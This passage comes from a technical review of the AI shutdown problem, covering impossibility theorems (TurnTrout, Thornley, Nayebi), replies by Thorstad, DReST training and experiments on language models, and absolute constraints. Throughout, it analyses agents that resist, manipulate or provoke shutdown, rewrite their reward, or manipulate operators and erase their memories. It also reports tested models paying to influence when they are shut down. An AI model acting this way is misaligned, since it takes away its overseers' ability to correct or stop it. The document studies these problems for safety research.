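The reply also requires the agent itself to be uncertain about its goals. The principal may have excellent reasons to doubt them while the agent has none, as with the sign error. The agent would need to consider such mistakes possible. It could then read an order to shut down as evidence of a wrong sign in its reward function, which would give it a reason to obey. Carey answers that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers will have to use approximations, and the agent will be incorrigible about any errors these leave out. He would rather have a system that follows shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of its beliefs and goals are wrong.

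## What the impossibility theorems prove

Utility indifference and the off-switch game fail because of particular problems that a better design might avoid. An impossibility theorem covers a whole class of agents. It shows that every agent that meets certain conditions will either resist correction or seek it, so a corrigible agent must violate at least one of them. The force of such a theorem depends on whether anyone could build a useful agent that does so.

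### Redirecting an agent to many policies

Yudkowsky has claimed that it is very hard to find a consistent utility function that makes an agent willing to let people shut it off without giving it an incentive to manipulate them into doing so. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, found no formal analysis of this claim, so he produced one in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern). He calls an agent corrigible if it lets people change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and has no incentive to manipulate them.

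An agent starts at B, the middle of three places A, B and C, and acts for ten steps. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. On the first step it can disable correction, after which it can move freely between the three places. If it does anything else, its operators replace its policy with one that leads to A. The agent is weakly corrigible to the new policy if at least one of its best plans leaves correction enabled, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

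If the reward can depend on whether the operators corrected the agent, there are four possible endings: at A after a correction, or at A, B or C with correction disabled. If the four have different values, the agent accepts correction only when the corrected ending has the highest value, which is true of a quarter of the ways to order them. With *n* places the fraction is 1/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as the agent's options grow. This fraction counts reward functions and doesn't measure how often training would produce each one. TurnTrout also points out that an agent that accepts correction towards A in this setting already wanted to go to A, so the correction has taught it nothing.

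Operators want to be able to change their minds, so the agent should accept a new policy that leads to A, to B or to C. Let *c*(A) be the reward for ending at A after a correction and *d*(A) the reward for ending there with correction disabled, and likewise for B and C. The agent is strictly corrigible to the policy that leads to C if and only if

*c*(C) > max{*d*(A), *d*(B), *d*(C)}.

It is weakly corrigible if ≥ holds instead. What follows depends on whether the reward distinguishes corrected endings from the others:

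- If it doesn't, then *c*(C) = *d*(C), and strict corrigibility would require *c*(C) to be greater than itself. Weak corrigibility to all three policies requires each place to be worth at least as much as the best one, so all three must have the same value. This is the trivial exception: an agent with a constant reward accepts correction because it doesn't care what happens.
- If it does, the designers can give every corrected ending a reward of 1 and every other ending 0. The agent is then strictly corrigible to all three policies. But if the operators have no plans to correct it and it can manipulate them into doing so, the same rewards make it manipulate them.

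A reward function over final states gives a single ranking of those states and of lotteries over them, and that ranking doesn't change with the environment. A corrigible agent must accept corrections its operators intend without seeking ones they don't. In TurnTrout's model, no single ranking of final states produces both behaviours, which is the incoherence his title refers to.

To avoid the problem, a commenter on the post suggests adding endings in which the operators leave the agent alone and it has not disabled anything. Holtman's compensating reward would make these exactly as valuable as the corrected endings, and disabled endings would be worth less. The agent would then have no incentive to disable correction or to seek it. TurnTrout replies that manipulation would still be tied for best, so the agent isn't strictly corrigible. Making uncorrected endings slightly better than corrected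 ones would break the tie, but it would also give the agent a reason to avoid correction by any method that leaves no trace in the final state. In the same commenter's example of manipulation without a trace, a human is going to correct the agent at step 2 anyway, and the agent manipulates him at step 1 and erases his memory of it.

Another commenter gives a simpler example. An agent in a corridor should walk right when a switch is at R and left when the switch is at L. If its operators flip the switch back and forth, the agent passes the same spot in both directions. An agent that always moves towards positions it ranks higher can never return to where it was, so no fixed ranking of positions produces this behaviour.

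### The limits of TurnTrout's result

TurnTrout proved his result only for this small decision process. He reports that it still holds if the reward also depends on the agent's last action. He is less sure about a reward added up over all ten steps, because designers could then penalise the disabling action itself, which he regards as a "hacky prohibition". A commenter replies that the proof may show such prohibitions are necessary, and adds that the proof fails when the reward can score the whole history.

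TurnTrout also assumed that the agent cannot influence which policy its operators install, though in practice it often could. The more the operators' choice depends on what the agent does, the less reason the agent has to avoid correction, since some available correction may suit its original goal. But the agent then has more reason to manipulate the operators into choosing that correction.

TurnTrout discusses one kind of reward that partly escapes the result. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with what would happen if it did nothing. If doing nothing leads to immediate shutdown, preventing the shutdown changes that ability drastically, so the penalty is large. If doing nothing leaves the agent running, it gets a large penalty for shutting itself down. The ranking of outcomes therefore depends on how the environment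 works, unlike a fixed ranking of final states. He doesn't consider this a solution, because it works only in a narrow range of situations.

In a note added in 2023, he calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post treats a reward function as the agent's goal and assumes the agent behaves optimally. In real training, the reward mostly determines how the network's parameters change, and the resulting policy isn't optimal for anything so simple. The result remains relevant to anyone who wants to write down a utility function over final states and have an agent maximise it, but it is weak evidence about what training will produce.

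### An agent that prefers not to be switched off

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves a theorem about a wider class of agents, which need not have a utility function. Thornley requires less of the agent than Soares and colleagues do. It should shut down when the button is pressed, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

The setting is a "shutdown-influencing state", which has the same three options as the shutdown example. The agent's choice affects only the probability of a press, so it uses no resources and doesn't change what would happen after a press or without one. The agent's prospects are *P* after a press and *U* without one. Both are lotteries over complete histories, which include the agent's own past actions.

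The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each present action gives it.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states.
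- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- Transitivity: the axiom of that name from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one.

An agent that meets all six will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers *U* to *P*, and to cause one if it prefers *P* to *U*.

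To see why, take an agent that prefers to stay on, with the probabilities from the shutdown example: 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. By Backward Induction, it treats each action as a lottery between *P* and *U* with those odds. The proof then has four steps:

1. *U* after leaving the button alone differs from *U* after tampering only in the record of what the agent did. The two indifference conditions make the agent indifferent between them. The same is true of *P*.
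2. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers *U* to *P* after one of the actions, it does so after all of them.
3. Compare two lotteries in which the agent has left the button alone, one with a 0.1 chance of a press and one with a 0.5 chance. By Better Chances, it prefers the first.
4. Since the agent doesn't care about the record, it is just as happy with a 0.1 chance of a press that it got by tampering. It therefore prefers preventing a press to leaving the button alone, and by the same reasoning to causing a press.

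As in the shutdown example, the strength of the preference doesn't matter when tampering uses no resources. But the theorem doesn't apply if the agent has no preference between *U* and *P*. Utility indifference is meant to produce such an agent, which Thornley notes would violate Option Set Independence.

### Indifference to tampering

Most of the six conditions are hard to give up. An agent that violates Backward Induction doesn't think even one step ahead, so it would be of little use. Better Chances looks like a minimum requirement for sensible action under uncertainty. Thornley thinks a useful agent might violate Transitivity or the condition about shifted probabilities, but he doesn't see how violating either would keep it from tampering.

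Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is much easier to question. It allows the agent to care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button, and only rules out caring about whether the agent itself interfered. This is natural for an agent that values only results, but not for one that objects to tampering as such. That agent prefers staying on after leaving the button alone to staying on after tampering, so the proof fails at the first step.

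Such an agent can satisfy the other five conditions and still maximise expected utility, as long as its utility function is defined over histories and so reflects the tampering. The theorem therefore shows that an agent with a preference about the button needs a further reason not to tamper with it, not that expected utility maximisation and shutdown are incompatible.

### Usefulness and patience

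Thornley's two other theorems suggest that useful agents will often have a preference about the button and will make sacrifices to act on it. The second theorem adds the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of Completeness, under which any lack of preference must be indifference. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts prefers more facts to fewer among short histories and among long ones. If it is indifferent between a short history with four facts and a long one with three, it must prefer a long history with four facts to that short one, because it prefers four facts to three among long histories. It can therefore be indifferent between any given short history and at most one long history. If histories of each length can contain zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short history with a long one, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of them.

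This matters because shutdown makes a history shorter. The more finely an agent distinguishes between outcomes, the more often it will care whether somebody presses the button. Thornley says he is exploring agents that violate Completeness, so that they have no preference between histories of different lengths.

Thornley's third theorem deals with an objection to the simple setting, which is that tampering normally takes time and resources, and this might be enough to deter the agent. He replies that the deterrent weakens as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that a second step without any discoveries is worth nothing to it. It then prefers finding nothing at first and 101 facts later to finding 50 facts and being off from the second step onwards, so it would give up the 50 facts to prevent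 the shutdown. More generally, for every such trade that an agent with complete and transitive preferences would make, it is willing to give up something now either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one.

Designers could make the agent impatient, so that tampering is never worth the effort. Thornley finds this promising, but any impatience makes the agent less useful, and even a minimally patient agent will sometimes make a sacrifice to manipulate the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* may avoid this trade-off. Its agent has no patience at all but can still carry out long plans, because their value is already built into its immediate reward.

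### An agent that can rewrite its reward

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) lets the agent replace its own reward, an action that TurnTrout and Thornley leave out. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent cannot fully observe, so it relies on its beliefs about them. At each step it receives a single number as its reward, and it maximises the expected total, in which a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

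The environment has three special features:

- An OFF action shuts the agent down, after which its reward is 0 for ever.
- A REWIRE action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant *r̄*, which is more than twice the largest reward the agent could otherwise get.
- In some catastrophic states, the agent's reward is positive even though humans consider them bad.

Nayebi takes his five criteria from the shutdown-button problem of Soares and colleagues. One of them requires the agent to build only obedient successors. His proposition is that no single reward of this kind satisfies all five criteria in every environment with these features.

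The proof has three parts. In the first, OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it when carrying on is worth more than 0. In the second, REWIRE is worth *r̄*/(1 − γ), which is more than the agent can get from any plan that leaves the reward alone. Suppose γ is 0.9, the largest genuine reward is 1 and *r̄* is 2.1. Then the agent can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 without rewiring, but 21 if it rewires at once. In the third, Nayebi adds a hidden route from the catastrophic states to a new state that pays *r̄*/2, or 1.05 in the example. This is still more than any genuine reward, so the best plan leads through a catastrophe. Nayebi concludes from these results that the agent violates two of the criteria: having no incentive to prevent shutdown, and pursuing the original goal.

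Most of this conclusion rests on REWIRE. The first part shows only that the agent won't switch itself off when it has something better to do. Nobody has asked it to stop, and an agent that switched itself off unasked would violate the criterion against causing a press. If the state of the environment includes the button, designers could make every step after a press worth less than 0, and the agent would then choose OFF. This could give it a reason to prevent the press, but the proposition doesn't address that problem of balancing the two branches. The third part is about rewards that fail to penalise catastrophes. An agent that could reach REWIRE wouldn't take the hidden route, because *r̄* is twice the reward from that route.

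REWIRE also works only on an agent that values the reward signal itself. Nayebi's agent welcomes a change of goal because it counts the new rewards as genuine. The agent described by Soares and colleagues resists such a change because it judges the change by its present goal. If Nayebi's agent judged REWIRE that way, it would see no benefit in a larger number that corresponded to nothing it now values.

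Even if the agent values the signal, the proposition has little to do with corrigibility in particular. An agent that can set its own reward to *r̄* would give up any task. Once it had done so, it would resist shutdown because shutdown would deprive it of *r̄* at every step. The designers cannot prevent this by choosing larger rewards, because *r̄* is defined as more than twice their maximum. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help either, since REWIRE replaces that reward too, and Nayebi extends the proof to that case.

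His own alternative to a single reward uses five terms and gives the most weight to deference to humans. But he combines the terms in a weighted sum, which is also a single number, and proves that this sum makes the agent corrigible in a one-step game that has no REWIRE action. The proposition is therefore better evidence that a reward-seeking agent must not be able to alter its reward than it is that no single scale can express corrigibility.

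### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad accepts that Thornley's theorem is valid, but he thinks it describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, and he doubts that it shows how an agent would behave if people asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it than not. When the dog is told to drop it, that preference reverses and the dog drops it.

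Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, at which a human may ask the agent to shut down. This changes two things before the agent decides what to do about the button. One is what the agent believes, because a request is evidence that staying on may end badly, especially if the human can express how worried she is. Suppose that in the shutdown example a catastrophe would be worth −1,000 to the agent. If the request convinces it that staying on has more than about a 0.8 per cent chance of causing one, staying on is worth less than 2, and the agent prefers to shut down. Thornley's theorem still applies, but now it implies that the agent will try to get the button pressed. Thorstad accepts this, because he drops the ban on provoking a shutdown.

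This part of the reply has the same weakness as the off-switch game. If an agent is confident that the human is mistaken, or doesn't care about what worries her, a request will not change its preference.

The request also becomes part of the agent's history. Even if an agent that cares about human wishes is indifferent to tampering with the button when nobody has asked for anything, it is unlikely to be indifferent between a history in which people asked it to stop and it complied, and one in which it blocked the button instead. If it isn't indifferent, it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the theorem no longer shows that it will tamper.

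But the agent can also act before anyone makes a request. Its history then contains no command to disobey, and Thorstad allows that it may be indifferent to tampering. If it prefers to stay on, Thornley's theorem predicts that it will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad's version of the problem requires that the agent not try to prevent requests, so the agent must care about people's ability to express their wishes as well as the wishes they have already expressed.

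### Training an aversion to tampering

Thornley argues that if trainers taught an agent to dislike tampering, nobody could be confident of the result. One reason is that the aversion might not be general enough. Trainers could penalise the agent whenever it blocked a human's access to the button, until it reliably stopped. A capable agent could still hide behaviour that would make people press the button, talk them out of pressing it, threaten them, set up a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. If the trainers penalised each of these methods, the agent might learn a list of forbidden methods instead of a general aversion. Thornley considers this a real possibility because there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as button manipulation. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell which of the two the agent has learned.

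He also worries that the aversion would be too weak. Suppose tampering itself reduces the agent's utility by 5. In the shutdown example, preventing a press gains only 3.2, so the agent leaves the button alone. If it later finds an opportunity that raises the value of continued operation from 10 to 30, preventing a press gains 0.4 × 28 = 11.2, so it tampers. Training would not have revealed this weakness unless it included stakes that high.

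Thorstad answers that trainers would need to instil this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who asked it to stop. He agrees with Thornley that it is hard to build an agent that always does what we want, but compares this to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants and still won't eat him. He thinks the difficulty falls far short of showing that an agent would be so indifferent to human wishes that it would continue towards an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

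Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish such indifference, but his reply doesn't establish that training will instead produce a concern for human wishes that persists in unfamiliar situations and when the stakes are high. The disagreement depends partly on whether tampering is a natural concept. If it is, an agent might learn a general aversion to it from a limited number of examples, and Thornley's first worry would be much weaker. His second worry would remain, since an agent can recognise tampering and still find it worthwhile.

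| Result | Assumption that does the work | What escapes if it is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| TurnTrout: strict corrigibility to many policies is incoherent | The reward depends only on the final state and ranks states the same way in every environment | Agents whose reward depends on their history or on how the environment works |
| Thornley, first theorem: an agent with a preference about the button will tamper with it | The agent is indifferent to whether it tampered | Agents with a sufficiently general and strong aversion to tampering |
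| Thornley, second theorem: discriminating agents often have such a preference | The agent's preferences are complete | Agents with no preference between shorter and longer histories |
| Thornley, third theorem: patient agents make sacrifices to tamper | The agent gives up early gains for larger later ones | Agents that care only about immediate reward |
| Nayebi: no single reward meets all five criteria | The agent can replace its reward with a larger one and values the new reward as if it were genuine | Agents that cannot alter their reward, or that judge the change by their present reward function |

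## Designs that give up a complete ranking or a single scale

Thornley's second theorem applies only to agents with complete preferences, and he proposes to avoid it by training agents that have no preference between some histories. Nayebi keeps a numerical score but gives obedience far more weight than the task. Another proposal forbids some acts whatever their expected value. All three are meant to keep the agent good at its task.

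### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley wants an agent that has preferences between many pairs of trajectories (histories) in which shutdown comes at the same time, but none between trajectories in which it comes at different times. He calls this condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always picks A when offered both, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks each. In Thornley's example, a customer chooses at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function represents these choices, because plain mint and mint with chips would both have to be worth exactly as much as pistachio. A POST agent chooses at random between the long history and the short one,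 however good the long one becomes.

Thornley argues that this would not make the agent resist shutdown at random, because outside training a competent agent never chooses between histories of fixed length. Whatever it does, it gives every possible shutdown time some probability, since no evidence could ever raise a probability of zero. Its options are therefore lotteries over the same set of lengths, and POST allows preferences between them.

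Suppose that in the shutdown example, tampering with the button reduces the agent's utility by 0.1 whatever happens next.

| The agent's choice | Probability of a press | Value if pressed | Value if not pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Prevent pressing | 0.1 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 |

An expected utility maximiser prevents the button from being pressed. A POST agent leaves the button alone. It compares the options separately for each shutdown time, and not tampering is better in both cases. Tampering would only make the longer history more likely, and the agent doesn't prefer longer histories to shorter ones. The agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

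The conclusion that the agent won't resist shutdown needs four further conditions:

- The lack of preference extends from single histories to lotteries that have no shutdown time in common. Thornley derives this from POST and three weaker conditions.
- The agent does not pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. A customer who has no favourite flavour would not bribe the seller to bias a wheel that picks one.
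- When there are more than two options, the agent never picks one if it prefers another that is available.
- Resisting shutdown always uses up something the agent values.

Thornley expects training to teach agents not to spend resources on influencing when they are shut down. A robot that bribed a barista to hand it one of two identical cups of coffee would waste its user's money, so training would remove the habit. But that user doesn't care which cup arrives, whereas most users do care whether an agent is shut down before it finishes the job. Ordinary training for performance would therefore reward the agent for spending resources to stay on.

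The condition about resources can also fail. An agent that wants paperclips might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley regards this as accidental and suggests having several ways to shut the agent down. Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken button, since repair uses resources and makes an early shutdown more likely. Neutrality doesn't guarantee that subagents will be obedient either, although Thornley points out that the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral.

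### Choosing without the probability of shutdown

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose an agent can earn its user either 1 dollar now and nothing later, or nothing now and 3 dollars later. Investing is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among lotteries of any single length, and adds Transitivity and a weak form of Independence. He derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses the option X with the largest value of

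Σ *u*(X | *l*),

where the sum runs over the possible shutdown times *l*, and *u*(X | *l*) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at time *l*. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can scale the utilities to give some shutdown times more weight.

This rule is the expected utility formula without the probabilities of the shutdown times. An agent that follows it behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it will be shut down. The rule also ranks every pair of options that share the same possible shutdown times. Thornley thinks a competent agent's options always share them. If so, the agent's preferences would be complete when it is in use, and the gaps in them would matter mainly in training.

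The agent still isn't an expected utility maximiser, because the rule violates Independence. In the table above, leaving the button alone scores 2 + 10 = 12 and preventing a press scores 11.8. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent faces this choice at all. If it doesn't, it gets nothing, and early and late shutdown are equally likely. Before the toss, a plan to leave the button alone scores 1 + 5 = 6, but a plan to prevent the press scores about 0.3 + 6.4 = 6.7. Preventing the press makes late shutdown more common when the agent has something valuable to do, which raises the average value of a late shutdown. An agent that planned before the toss would therefore plan to prevent the press.

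Thornley discusses a related exception, in which an agent treats its survival as evidence. If it resists and survives, it may conclude that it is powerful and will achieve a lot. He answers that surviving after cooperating would also be good news, because it would suggest that humans approve of its actions. He adds that surviving after resisting feebly would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting. Neither answer applies to the coin toss, where the benefit comes from preventing the shutdown and grows with the agent's success.

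### Exploitation through trades

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent holds a good long history. A trader offers to swap it for a short one, and the agent, having no preference between them, may accept. The trader then offers to swap the short history for a long one slightly worse than the first, and the agent may accept again. It now has a worse history than it started with, although neither swap went against its preferences. An agent that foresaw this might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself, and would then no longer satisfy POST.

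Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself with resolute choice, making a plan and keeping to it. After giving up the good long history, it refuses any later swap for a worse long history. Wentworth's share market avoids exploitation in a similar way, because the trades it accepts depend on its past. Some philosophers consider resolute choice irrational because past events should not affect a preference between present options. Thornley thinks this doesn't matter to an engineer, who only needs to know that an agent can choose this way. He is right that a money pump gives such an agent no reason to complete its preferences, but designers would have to train resolute choice as well as POST. Resolute choice could also backfire in the coin example, since an agent that kept to its plan would go on to tamper.

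### Training with DReST

To train POST, an agent needs a reason to vary its shutdown time at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays the same environment several times in a row and cannot observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In round *i*, an agent that collects coins worth *c* receives

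λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) · *c*/*m*.

Here *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a history of the length it chose, *k* is the number of available lengths, *a* is how many times it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of longer histories, and the power of λ penalises repetition.

With two lengths, two rounds and λ = 0.9, an agent that always collects as much as it can receives a reward of 1 in the first round. In the second, it receives about 0.95 if it repeats its choice of length and about 1.05 if it switches. An agent with no memory cannot switch deliberately. If it chooses the long history with probability *p*, it repeats its choice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lowest when *p* is one half. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with more than one round, every policy that maximises the DReST reward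 chooses each length with equal probability and performs as well as possible within each.

Neutrality is measured as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(*l*) · log₂ Pr(*l*). With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90:10 split and 0 if the agent always makes the same choice. Usefulness is measured as the share of the available coins that the agent collects at each length, averaged over lengths in proportion to how often it chooses them.

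Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents, which stored their policy in a lookup table, to navigate a single small grid. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this carries over to neural networks and to new environments. Its grids contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one, the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it moves onto the button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4. The agents were trained on 976 grids and tested on 200, none of which was a rotated or mirrored version of a training grid.

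Agents trained with an ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0 on the test grids and a usefulness of 0.667 or 0.635, depending on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with DReST had a neutrality of 0.747 or 0.769, and a usefulness of 0.742 with both algorithms. Cullen and colleagues did not expect the gain in usefulness. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

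The same team also trained four language models on 2,048 prompts, with results reported in an October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Each prompt describes a task, such as analysing a dataset, and asks the model to choose an early or late shutdown and a better or worse piece of work. On new kinds of task, the DReST models nearly always chose the better work and had a neutrality between 0.65 and 0.88. A model equally likely to choose either shutdown time would score about 0.90 on average, rather than 1, because the estimate uses only eight answers per prompt.

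A harder test measures whether the models will accept lower scores to influence when they are shut down, an option that was absent from the training prompts. In one prompt, the model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, in which case its work scores 9. It can spend time on a script that lowers the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50 but lowers the score for either shutdown time, so a neutral agent would never use it. The table shows how often the models took such actions, first on the main test and then on prompts where the gain in expected score was small.

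| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST moved all four models towards Neutrality, but on the main test they still gave something up to influence their shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers. Randomness alone doesn't explain the change, because two of the models fell below 50 per cent on the small-gain prompts, and more random answers could only have brought them down to about 50 per cent. When influencing shutdown improved the work without lowering the score for either shutdown time, the DReST models still did it in 95 to 100 per cent of answers.

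An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a stronger effect in two smaller models, with DReST roughly halving the probability of influencing shutdown. The team later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of its results, and it reran the experiments with random ordering and a short period of reasoning before each answer. Because all these prompts only elicit what a model says it would choose in a described situation, they don't test whether an agent working on a real task would let someone stop it.

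### The cost in performance

The measure of usefulness leaves out the benefit of having more time. Thorstad gives an example of a game on a grid that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths, so it often ends with fewer coins. Both agents score perfectly on usefulness, because each collects as much as possible in the time it has. In larger grids where the extra steps lead to more coins, the neutral agent's loss can grow without limit.

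Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he is jailed for tax evasion, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes. He overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley calls this fault recklessness and gives another example. An agent can earn its user 1 dollar by working, with a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, or 2 dollars by stealing, with a 99 per cent chance. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another 100 dollars. Working has an expected value of 100 dollars and stealing 3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns more whether or not it is shut down early.

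Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, because it won't resist. They can repeat this for each fault they discover, although the theft will already have happened. A neutral agent can also still avoid some dangers. If shutdown means receiving a particular signal, a robot hit by a car has not been shut down, so it can still make an effort to avoid traffic.

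This limits the loss but doesn't remove it. An agent that needs more time to finish a valuable job won't give up anything to get it, even when its principal would gladly agree. The principal would have to set the running time or grant the extension without requiring the agent to give anything up. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, which they plan to test separately. Thorstad mainly argues that designers should not accept such losses before they have good evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown in catastrophic situations. Someone who thinks such resistance is likely could accept his example and still want neutral agents.

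### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi keeps the probabilities and divides the agent's goals by importance. His one-round model extends the off-switch game by letting the agent send the human messages. The agent's score has five components:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the off switch stays as likely to work as it would have been without the agent's action, and negative otherwise.
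3. Truthfulness is +1 if every statement the agent makes is true, and −1 if any is false.
4. Caution is a penalty between 0 and −1 for side effects, based on attainable utility preservation. In the published version, the side effects can include changes to the agent's own values.
5. Task utility is the ordinary value of the result, between −*B* and *B*.

Nayebi multiplies the components by weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0 and adds them up. The weights must also satisfy three conditions:

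- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₄ > (2*B*/|*c*|)·α₅

In effect, *c* is the smallest side-effect penalty that must still outweigh the task. With *B* = 1 and *c* = −0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three conditions. Acting instead of waiting loses 2 × 10 = 20 points on deference. The agent could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so it waits. Leaving switch access out of this calculation is safe only if waiting never harms the switch more than acting would.

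Nayebi proves that in a one-round game every optimal policy waits for the human, preserves the switch, tells the truth, minimises side effects and otherwise pursues the task. This holds even if the human is imperfectly rational or knows less than the agent. Unlike in the original off-switch game, the agent's waiting doesn't depend on learning from the human, so it keeps waiting after its uncertainty has gone. But this definition of truthfulness doesn't rule out all manipulation, since an agent can mislead someone by carefully selecting true statements.

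A second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning. The probability of a failure is at most *C* × (planning error + 4 × learning error), where *C* depends on how far the weights exceed the required gaps. For the weights above, *C* is 3.2, so if the sum in brackets is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 per cent. The learning error is the largest error in the score over all possible histories, so designers would have to know that the learned score is nearly right everywhere, including in situations that never came up in training.

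Nayebi extends the bound over many rounds to agents that create other agents, provided that each component is learned accurately on average and planning is nearly optimal. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. He rules this out only by assuming that the human always stops an action she expects to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

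### Whether large weights amount to a priority ordering

Nayebi calls his combination lexicographic. In a true lexicographic ordering, a lower component counts only when all the higher ones are tied. No gain on the task could then make up for even a tiny expected loss of deference. Such an ordering violates the Continuity axiom, and no real-valued utility function represents it.

A weighted sum, by contrast, gives each history a single number, and the agent maximises its expected value, which is ordinary expected utility maximisation over histories. The gaps between the weights are large enough to deter a violation that is sure to happen, but the agent can still accept a small risk of one in exchange for a benefit. With the weights above, a false statement loses 12 points. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that a helpful statement is true, making it loses only 0.6 points on average and can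 gain as much as 2 on the task. The agent therefore makes the statement, and one time in twenty it is false. This may be sensible, but it does not give truth absolute priority.

The weighted sum is also a single reward, so Nayebi's no-go proposition would apply to it if the agent could use REWIRE to replace its reward. A penalty for changing its values would not stop an agent that counted the larger replacement reward as genuine. A true priority ordering would not necessarily help either, since such an agent would favour a change that raised its highest-priority component. Nayebi's design is better evidence that expected utility maximisation can produce deference than that designers have to abandon expected utility maximisation.

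### Acts ruled out whatever their value

Mitchell Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. Such a constraint could forbid an agent to block a shutdown or a change to its goals, even when blocking would have a higher expected value. Barrington accepts that such an agent doesn't maximise expected value, but argues that it need not behave irrationally and that its environment won't push it to become a maximiser.

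Almost anything an agent does has some chance of interfering with a shutdown. For example, a new machine might fail and cut off a signal. If the constraint forbids every act that carries such a chance, the agent can do almost nothing. If the agent instead minimises the chance first and considers its task only to break ties, it will spend its resources on ever more checks of the shutdown system. Soares and colleagues warned of the same waste.

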